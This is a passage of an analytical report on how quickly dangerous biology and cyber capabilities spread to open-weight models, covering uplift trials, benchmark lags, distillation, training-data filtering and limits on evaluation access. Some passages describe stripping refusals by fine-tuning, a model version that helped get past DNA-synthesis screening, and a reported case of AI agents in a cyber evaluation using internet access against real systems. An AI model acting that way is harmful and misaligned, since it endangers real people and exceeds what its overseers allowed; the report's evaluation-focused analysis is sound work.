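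Newer evidence is less detailed. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both biology and cyber, but The Next Web reports a single result for both, that the model is "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and gives no scores. It is unclear what "a few months behind" means, since GPT-5.5 was only about two months old when Z.AI released GLM-5.2.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a more precise figure, putting closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. But this figure is for capabilities in general, and it matches Epoch AI's estimate for its general index. A coder who uses it to enter "four months" for biology is probably relying on a general index without saying so.

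The evidence is better for an absolute threshold, such as a tier defined by whether anyone can download a model that beats expert virologists on written laboratory problems. The retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts on the VCT. DeepSeek R1 was a few points lower on average. Even if R1 had been ten points behind o3 on the VCT, it would have scored about 34%, compared with 22% for the experts. So open-weight models had very probably passed this threshold by the summer of 2025, however far they lagged behind closed models.

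#### Willingness to answer

SecureBio's BioTIER test uses 542 prompts to measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than American models.

Since skilled teams can train refusals away, this difference matters mainly for novices who use a model as they download it.

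Closed models can also lose part of their protection unexpectedly. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, on getting past the safety checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary customers would not have got this help, but someone who found a way around the filters might have.

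### What people achieve with a model's help

Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare the results. Most trials test only written work, and their results differ sharply from those of the one large laboratory trial.

#### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. They attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of work on viral genetics. The main outcome was completion of the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI help achieved, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Only nine people in total completed the core set, and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

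There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

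The null result on the core tasks is only weak evidence against a moderate benefit. With about 76 people in each group and so few completing the tasks, the trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if AI help raised the completion rate from 6.6% to over 20%. The result does count against the claim that mid-2025 models let ordinary people do advanced laboratory work. Those models already outscored expert virologists on the VCT, so the trial also shows that a model can score well on a written test without enabling ordinary people to do the practical work.

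The study of novices doesn't show how much newer models would help, and written test scores can't settle that either. The best VCT score has since risen from 44% to about 61%, but if a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back, better answers may not help them much. However, newer models make fewer mistakes that mislead a beginner, and people have had more practice using AI models.

The trial's results also don't apply to people with training, who can ask better questions, can notice wrong answers, and already have the hands-on skills that novices lack. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with such people. A smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), with ten novices, also found no significant benefit.

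Before Hong and colleagues published, Ho and Berg warned that a laboratory trial can overstate the help a model gives if the trial supplies equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, or if its tasks are too simple. They said a trial can also understate that help if it is too short, or if the participants are less determined than an attacker would be.

#### On written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written and computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

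The low end of this interval is slightly above the high end of the interval in the laboratory trial. The comparison is rough because one study measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success at physical tasks. But the difference is large enough to suggest that written tests greatly overstate what a novice gains in the laboratory.

Novices with models also did worse than the models alone, apparently because they overruled correct answers or asked for the wrong things. A user can therefore fall short of the model's own score, even in written work. A coder who finds that a model beats experts can't conclude from these data that anyone with the model does too.

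Other trials asked people to plan an attack on paper, and experts then graded the plans:

- Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in a RAND study, found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. All the plans had serious flaws. The participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help.
- OpenAI (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, and gave them a research version with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was significant.
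- Anthropic (2026) reports a trial with PhD-level biologists in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI models scored 0.64 on average and those without scored 0.37, a significant difference. Even the best plan was not fully workable.

Newer models seem to give more help with planning, but part of this trend may come from differences in the trials' tasks and grading. The OpenAI trial also provides weak evidence that experts gain more than students. If so, a tier based only on novices could show no change while models were already making trained people more dangerous.

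### Specialised biological tools

The models discussed so far are language models, which mostly help people use existing knowledge. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences. Scientists use them to design proteins or drugs and to predict how a change will affect a virus. Ho and Berg mention an argument that language models mainly spread existing abilities, while design tools could make the worst possible attack worse. General indexes do not score these tools, as the AlphaFold example showed.

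#### How open they are

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is the largest survey. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, mostly from universities. Some of the main results are:

| Practice | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model is public | 58% |
| Training data are public | 46% |
| Weights are public | 23% |
| Access only through the developer's service | 3.8% |
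| Any documented safeguards | 3.2% |
| Any documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

The survey includes leading language models such as GPT-5.2, and these account for more than half of all the models with safeguards. Among the other models, only 1.4% have safeguards. The researchers used AI to extract most of the data from papers but checked every entry on safeguards by hand. The survey can't cover tools that drug companies keep private.

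An older figure, that 3% of 375 biological tools have safeguards, is widely cited. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) repeats it from the International AI Safety Report 2026. It seems to come from an earlier Epoch AI survey, so the new figure of 3.2% is probably better. The new figure suggests that the share of tools with safeguards has changed little while the number of tools has grown.

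The same summary reports that 23% of the best-performing biological tools have a high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools is both. The ratings come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The sample is probably small, since 61.5% matches eight out of 13. The ratings describe what a tool might contribute to an attack, and nobody has shown that anyone has used one that way.

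#### Why the usual idea of a lag does not fit

For language models, a few rich companies reach a capability first, and others follow when the cost falls. Biological tools mostly don't follow this pattern, because they are cheap to train. Even the largest in Epoch AI's survey was trained with about a hundredth of the computing power of a leading language model, and most are far smaller. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than computing power does.

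The leading tools often start out in the most open tier. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), it does the work of several earlier tools and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Because there was no closed version for an open one to catch up with, a lag in months cannot describe this case, but a tier defined by who has access can.

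Scientists also build on each other's tools quickly. About one model in five in the survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of these fine-tuned models start from ESM-2, a family of protein models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out that the small size of these tools makes them easier to train, modify and share. People can probably use more than the 23% of models that have public weights, because someone with modest resources can often retrain a model when its developer publishes the code and data but not the weights.

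#### Who can use them

Even when biological tools are openly available, choosing the right one, running it and interpreting the results takes training that most people lack. AI agents based on language models may lower that barrier by operating the tools for their users. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which agents chose and ran several biological tools. It warns that agents might also help people recreate tools whose developers restrict access.

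In ReproBAIT, a SecureBio test, an AI agent has to rebuild a biological AI tool from the published papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the reference result, depending on the task, so in some cases its tool was better than the original. This suggests that withholding a tool's weights offers less protection if its developers publish a detailed paper.

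How far the ability to help with biological weapons has spread depends on both the biological tools and the AI agents that use them. The tools are often open to everyone, but the agents with the strongest results use closed models. GPT-5.5 often refused to use biological tools for tasks that could serve harmful purposes, although it sometimes gave a useful answer after refusing. Someone with an open-weight agent could remove its refusals, but might get less competent help.

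Anyone who designed a pathogen on a computer would also have to make it and test it repeatedly in a laboratory, where Hong and colleagues found that novices struggled with or without AI. For now, design tools are probably most useful to people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it, but no published trial has measured how much they gain.

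## Why do general and dangerous capabilities come apart?

Models that are better at most things are usually also better at hacking and hazardous biology. A general index is therefore a fair first estimate of either ability, and it may be good enough for a scenario that only needs to be accurate to within a year or so. It is much less reliable for placing one model on one date, which coding diffusion tiers requires.

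### How closely abilities move together

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely models' scores on general benchmarks move together. Ren and colleagues suspected that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. To check, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, and found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across models. This combination, called the first principal component, serves as a general ability score and accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the rescaled scores.

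They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, correlated 79% with general ability, where 100% would mean identical rankings. For comparison, two general benchmarks correlated 68% with each other on average, and the math sections of two American college entrance exams correlate about 82%.

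Tests of hazardous knowledge should follow the same pattern. WMDP is close in form to several of the 12 general benchmarks, and a model that has learned more biology has usually learned more dangerous biology too. But these models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open-weight models of early 2024, and almost any two abilities rise together across a range that wide. Ho and colleagues found a similar result in their newer work on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a single ability score accounts for 71% of the variation on an average benchmark, although they calculate the share differently.

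Recent hacking results also suggest that abilities don't divide neatly into "cyber" and "general". In July, CAISI published scores for GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on its security puzzles, on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench and on PortBench, its private test of rewriting programs. Across these four models, the correlation between the puzzles and PortBench works out at 0.97, compared with 0.78 between the puzzles and ExploitBench. Four models are too few for more than an illustration, but solving security puzzles may have more in common with ordinary programming than with writing browser exploits.

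### What a correlation over years conceals

A correlation calculated over several years mostly reflects the fact that newer models are better at everything. Suppose that general ability rises steadily, and that each model's hacking ability differs from what its general score predicts by a random amount with a standard deviation of four months of progress. For models released evenly over *W* months, the expected correlation between the two abilities is

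*r* = *s*/√(*s*² + 4²), where *s* = *W*/√12.

Over three years, *s* is 10.4 months and *r* is 0.93. Over six months, *s* is 1.7 months and *r* is 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. The errors are the same size in both cases. A coder who relies on the 0.93 correlation and uses a general index to estimate hacking capability could easily misplace a model by four months, which is as long as some of the lags the tiers are meant to capture.

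The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 shows how this can affect when models cross a threshold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and finds Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A planner extending the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level in about November. A few unusually strong models barely change a correlation over several years, but they can cross a threshold months earlier than forecast.

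Some observers missed the jump even after it happened. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks these observers used to compare them. Some results also came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear when testers used the April version and newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench.

### Three models, two kinds of lag

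The table puts the general and cyber lags of three open-weight models next to each other.

| Model | Lag on general tests | Lag on cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (Intelligence Index); about 6 (CAISI) | About 4 months (CAISI; UK AISI, short tasks); just under 7 (UK AISI, range) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (Intelligence Index); 8 (CAISI) | 5 months (UK AISI, short tasks); more than 7 (UK AISI, range) |
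| Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months (Intelligence Index); about 5.3 (preliminary ECI) | About 7 months (Irregular, first completed long scenario) |

On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 is about two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. The difference between cyber and the other three areas tested is probably a little larger, because the overall results include cyber. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber but did significantly worse on PortBench, the software test that no developer could have trained on.

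Kimi K3 has the opposite profile. In July it ranked just above Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, but it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.8, in tests that GLM's developer Z.AI ran for its *GLM-5.3* model card. The mismatch is more than five months when measured against the Intelligence Index, but less than two months against the ECI. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain, because UK AISI and CAISI based it on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

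Estimates of a model's lag differ between evaluators about as much as they differ between general and dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro's general lag is 2.2 or 8 months, depending on who measured it, so its cyber lag of about five months could look longer or shorter than that. The safest comparison uses the same evaluator for both lags, which is possible only for GLM-5.2 among these three models.

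Testing conditions can matter just as much on a single benchmark. CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known bug in a real program. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time when it got the least information about the bug and 17.12% when it got the most, about five times as often. A coder who compared scores from different information levels could therefore mistake a difference in testing conditions for a difference in capability.

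### Long attacks magnify small differences

Exam questions are scored separately, so a model that is slightly worse on each one gets a slightly lower total. An attack with many steps usually fails if any one of them fails. If an attack takes 32 steps, as on UK AISI's range, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*³². That is about 52% when *p* is 98%, and about 3% when *p* is 90%.

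The same formula also converts completion rates into per-step success rates. Kimi K3 completed the range in one attempt out of ten, which corresponds to about 93% per step, while the best closed models completed it in about 65% of attempts, which corresponds to 98.7%. Both would be excellent exam scores, but only the closed models would meet a tier that requires finishing the attack most of the time.

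Real steps are not independent, for several reasons:

- **One hard step can stop every run.** GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range and then stalled. If the obstacle is a skill the model lacks, running the attack again won't help, whereas the formula assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw.
- **Early steps affect later ones.** A password found on one machine may open five others, and a bad plan at the start can spoil everything after it.
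- **Models can recover from failures.** In Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 also built alternative connection paths, according to Pogorelec.

A model's chance of completing a long task depends heavily on whether it can recover from mistakes. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish 32 steps in fewer than one run in a thousand if it never retried. If it notices each failure and gets one more try, its chance per step rises to 96% and its chance of finishing to 27%. With two more tries per step, it finishes 77% of the time. Most exams don't test whether a model notices its failures and retries, so two models with equal exam scores can have very different success rates on long attacks.

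Kimi K3's runs suggest that some steps are harder than others. If every step had a 93% chance of success, the runs would have ended around step 12 on average, but they reached step 17. The early steps may be fairly easy, with a few later ones causing most of the failures, though with ten runs the difference could also be luck.

Finding flaws works differently, because many copies of a model can search at once and only one has to succeed. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program, and AISLE has a commercial interest because it sells security tools. But the result is consistent with open-weight models being closest to the frontier at finding flaws and furthest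 behind on long attacks.

When models search in parallel, someone has to check the results. In one campaign with CyberGym's methods, models produced 759 crashes, and people who sorted through them confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore make up for some of the difference with extra time and labour, which is much harder to do at step 20 of a break-in.

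### What copying another model may leave out

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass on a great deal of skill cheaply, but the new model can learn only from what the original produces. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set collected from its public models would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but little exploit writing.

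The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's uneven profile may come from training on the outputs of a model with safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which revealed skills that someone training on the models' outputs would have had trouble collecting. If the accusation is true, safeguards on closed models might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities even among competitors who copy those models.

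However, the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has published a comparison showing that Kimi K3 is weak specifically where Anthropic's filters are strict. Fable 5 had also been public for at most seven weeks when Kimi K3 came out, which left little time to collect and use its outputs, although later-stage training can be quick.

GLM-5.2 does not fit the hypothesis well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might itself be a product of distillation. If so, distillation did not prevent it from doing better in cyber than overall on CAISI's tests. Both suspicions could be correct if Z.AI added its own hacking training and Moonshot did not, but then that training would explain the difference at least as well as the filters.

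Several other explanations fit what is known about Kimi K3:

- **The closed frontier moved further in cyber.** Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both ahead of the cyber trend. Any competitor that kept improving at the usual pace would have fallen further behind in hacking that spring without any change in how it trained.
- **Moonshot had different priorities.** Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article, describes Moonshot as strongest at pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Z.AI's strength is post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.
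- **The Intelligence Index flatters Kimi K3.** On the ECI, where it does less well, there is much less of a mismatch to explain.
- **The tests underestimated it.** The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A poor setup can hide a great deal, as the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 showed.

The first explanation seems the simplest, since it needs no assumption about how Moonshot trained its model. Testing Kimi K3 on biology could help separate the explanations. Closed developers also block dangerous biology questions, so if distillation is the explanation, Kimi K3 should be weak there too. A jump in closed models' hacking ability would have no bearing on its biology results. Moonshot's published benchmarks for Kimi K3 included no biology test.

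### Later-stage training can raise one ability quickly

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a dangerous capability changing within a general one. Z.AI released it two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same base model of about 750 billion parameters, so all the gains came from post-training. The table uses Z.AI's own scores. The last column shows the factor by which the odds of success increased, if each score is treated as a probability of success.

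| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 times |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 times |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (a second exploit test) | 4.5% | 15.0% | 3.7 times |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 19.4% | 42.5% | 3.1 times |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (hard academic questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 times |

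These are a developer's figures for its own product, but on ExploitBench the Japanese institute and CAISI found broadly similar scores for GLM-5.3.

Exploit writing and long programming work both improved far more than academic knowledge. The gap seems to be between carrying out long tasks, which include exploit writing and software engineering, and knowing things. An index of long programming tasks is therefore a more promising proxy for hacking ability than an index of exams.

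Even an index weighted toward agent and coding tasks can miss a difference in hacking ability. The news analysis *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on the Intelligence Index, where agent and coding tests make up more than half of the score. GLM-5.3 did far better on ExploitBench, but tiers based on general benchmarks would group the two models together.

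#### Accident or design?

Accounts differ on whether Z.AI intended the gain in cyber ability. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities". According to the model card, these developed faster than the company expected. However, Axios reported that Z.AI specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

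Both accounts are partly right, because they describe different skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and this skill improved with more training, as intended. The model also got better at building exploits, which went beyond the company's aims.

The spillover is not very surprising, because CyberGym tasks require an input that crashes a program, and crashing the target is also near the bottom of ExploitBench's ladder of 16 abilities. A model rewarded for proving that flaws are real has probably practised the start of exploit writing. Earlier versions were also already improving fast on CyberGym, from 43.2% for GLM-5 to 68.7% for GLM-5.1, according to Z.AI's submissions to the public leaderboard.

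The table seems to contradict this account, because finding flaws, which Z.AI trained on purpose, improved much less than building exploits, which it did not. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially saturated CyberGym, so a large improvement at finding flaws could look small. Z.AI has also not published its training data, so outsiders can't check how much exploit building the practice environments included.

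Whether the gain in hacking ability was deliberate matters a good deal for the developer's responsibility but less for assigning a tier, since attackers can use the skill either way. Accidental gains are a reason to test hacking ability after every substantial round of post-training, including rounds aimed at something else.

#### A shorter route to a capability

According to the compute account of diffusion, developers reach a capability when training becomes cheap enough. GLM-5.3 is an example of a shorter route, in which a developer with a strong base model adds the missing skill by having the model practice it. This took Z.AI a lot of computing power and more training environments than its staff could build, so the company used AI agents to build some of them. A lone criminal could not easily do the same, but a well-funded group with downloaded weights might.

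Interconnects adds that developers can buy practice environments. American data companies reportedly sell to Chinese developers, and their products may include environments that leading American laboratories also use, though the newsletter is unsure how large this market is. It also argues that many companies buy data for the benchmarks on which they trail. If so, a developer that decides a dangerous capability matters could close its gap in that capability within a release or two, while its general lag hardly changes.

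### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can also weaken a single ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on tests of hazardous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

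An attacker can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, mostly failed after a few dozen steps of this. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the older methods withstood. This is a big advantage for an open-weight model.

Filtering protects less well against an attacker who has already found the right documents, because a filtered model could still use hazardous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. The tests also measured only knowledge, and the models were small. GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

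Filtering training data probably works better for some hazards than others. Dangerous virology makes up a fairly distinct body of writing, but hacking draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming, so removing it would damage the product a developer wants to sell. Filtering also protects specialised biological tools less well than large language models, because an attacker could restore the missing data more easily.

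Filtering can also make individual models safer without changing a capability's tier. Suppose five equally able open-weight models are available and four have had hazardous biology removed. Anyone can still download the fifth, so the capability is at the most open tier. Interconnects makes the same point about safety measures in general when it writes that the "lowest common denominator" determines how far a capability spreads. A coder therefore needs a biology score for the least protected capable model, which may not rank highest on general benchmarks.

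## Why are data on dangerous capabilities scarce?

Anyone can look up how a new model ranks in general ability. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index and the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same nine tests. There are also several hacking results for GLM-5.3, but the testers used different tasks and settings. There may be no biology results for it. The table shows who tests each kind of model.

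| Ability | Models | Who tests them | How often | Public scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Closed | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, CAISI, developers | Most major releases | Yes |
| General | Open-weight | The same testers | Most major releases | Yes, on the same scales |
| Cyber | Closed | Developers, UK AISI, CAISI, Irregular | Most leading releases, some before launch | Many |
| Cyber | Open-weight | UK AISI, CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Irregular, some developers | Leading Chinese releases since mid-2026 | Many, on differing tests |
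| Biology | Closed | Developers, SecureBio, UK AISI | Many leading releases, some before launch | Many, in developers' and SecureBio's reports |
| Biology | Open-weight | SecureBio, SaferAI, occasionally a developer | Irregularly | Few, mostly as comparisons in reports on closed models |

Testers now assess models' cyber capabilities quickly. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

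CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured the model's willingness to answer and the detail of its answers but not their accuracy, so it yields no score for ability. A model that invented a detailed but useless protocol would look more dangerous than one that knew the correct protocol and declined to share it. CAISI's capability tests include some biology questions, but only in general science exams that also cover physics and chemistry.

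### Private tests and the case for them

A good test of a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous to publish. A list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen, with a marking guide, would help someone trying to make one. One of SecureBio's tests asks an AI agent to design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA, and publishing the tasks with their answers would teach people how to do it. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio quotes the model's refusals but replaces the goal of the task with a placeholder.

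Keeping test questions secret also makes scores more reliable, because developers can't train on them. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but the model trailed the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

Outsiders can't repeat a private test or run it on the next model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but data on these models' biological capabilities are scarce because only a few organisations hold good biology questions.

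Evaluators can publish scores while keeping the test questions private, as CAISI did when it reported PortBench results for five models. One argument for withholding some scores as well is that an attacker could use high biology scores to choose which model to download, and nobody can recall a downloadable model once it is released. This argument seems weaker than the one for private questions, because an attacker can already guess from general indexes which models are strong, while people who screen DNA orders or plan for outbreaks would lose a warning if scores were withheld.

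Governments may also have data that the public lacks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, followed two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. The institute had also measured the cyber lag of open-weight models released in 2025, but it published no analysis of it until July 2026. It may now have a similar estimate for biology. Planners inside government should therefore ask for estimates that are missing from public tables, since they may exist.

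### Developers who publish nothing

Z.AI published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The Next Web reports that the company also published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from TechCrunch. American policy did not fill the gap, since the White House's new voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones.

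Two months later, Z.AI disclosed much more about GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company warned about the model's hacking ability and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It also published its own cyber scores, which put GLM-5.3 ahead of every closed model on CyberGym.

Developers have more reason to publish a score that ranks high than one that ranks low. If they publish mainly their best results, the public record will make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. But a developer worried about regulation has reason to withhold an alarming score. Nobody knows which incentive is stronger, so a missing score is not evidence that a model is weak or strong.

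The results of biological studies can also go unpublished. Meta's 2025 model card for its open-weight Llama 4 mentions a trial of how much the model helped novices but gives no numbers.

### Refusals that stop a test

SaferAI could not complete its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because of the model's refusals. It therefore had a complete result for the open-weight GLM-5.2 but not for one of the closed models it wanted for comparison.

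Even when a developer switches off a closed model's external filters, the model's refusals can limit testing. OpenAI disabled its biological filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model still refused most of the tasks in a test of protein design with specialised tools. SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few remaining attempts. Two SecureBio experts also had trouble finding the limits of the model's knowledge because it refused questions in their fields.

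Testers who do get a score must decide how to count refusals. GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35% of the questions in SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens. If refusals counted as wrong answers, the model could not score above 65% however much it knew. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which can bias the score in either direction. OpenAI counted them as correct in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Two biology scores are comparable only if the testers treated refusals the same way.

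### Limited access, time and hardware

Outside testers of closed models depend on the developer's permission. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- With black-box access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
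- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers the whole model, including the ability to train it further.

Testers often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The safety organisation Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Its three experts spent about 22 hours in total talking to the model, which is very little time to look for unexpected abilities in several fields of biology.

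More access would make some tests more precise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, ten attempts would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, whereas a tester who could see the model's probabilities could often read the rate off directly. Testers who are told which tests the company has already run can look for what those tests missed, and testers with more time can repeat surprising results to catch false alarms.

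Companies have reasons to limit outside testers' access to their models. Outsiders can work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. A malicious tester given a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it in a real attack, and a firm that tests several companies' models might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated liaison. That seems plausible for ordinary tests, but their evidence comes mostly from other industries, where a leak would rarely give someone a working weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

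Anyone may test an open-weight model, at any depth and for as long as they like, but they need the hardware to run it. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each of its roughly 750 billion parameters in a single byte, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, and it takes at least six of Nvidia's H200 chips to hold them. A university group may not be able to afford that many chips for weeks of testing.

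Hosting also limited the tests of Kimi K3, so its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The model's size may have contributed, although UK AISI and CAISI do not mention it as a cause. They published before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights, so they presumably relied on someone else's servers. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, while CAISI's set of security puzzles has 285. If every task were equally informative, the margin of error would be about 2.8 times as wide with ExploitBench alone as with both sets.

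The tests can do harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs they used it against real systems. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. The pause probably overlapped with the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. The new controls are sensible, but a model may perform worse in tests with restricted internet access than it would for an attacker who gives it full access.

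### Tests that have become too easy

If one model gets 98% on a test and another gets 99%, the second model's odds of success are twice as high, a gap of about 120 points on CAISI's scale. But on a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 98% will often score anywhere from 95 to 100, so the test can't show which model is better.

Evaluators then need harder tests, and each replacement leaves gaps in the data. CAISI now lists two older cyber tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench, as historical benchmarks. Their results still count toward its overall cyber scores, which lets it compare old and new models. But the newer tests lack results for some older models. In CAISI's July table, DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score, and its score on the security puzzles is estimated from a subset of them.

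### Errors in the scores that do exist

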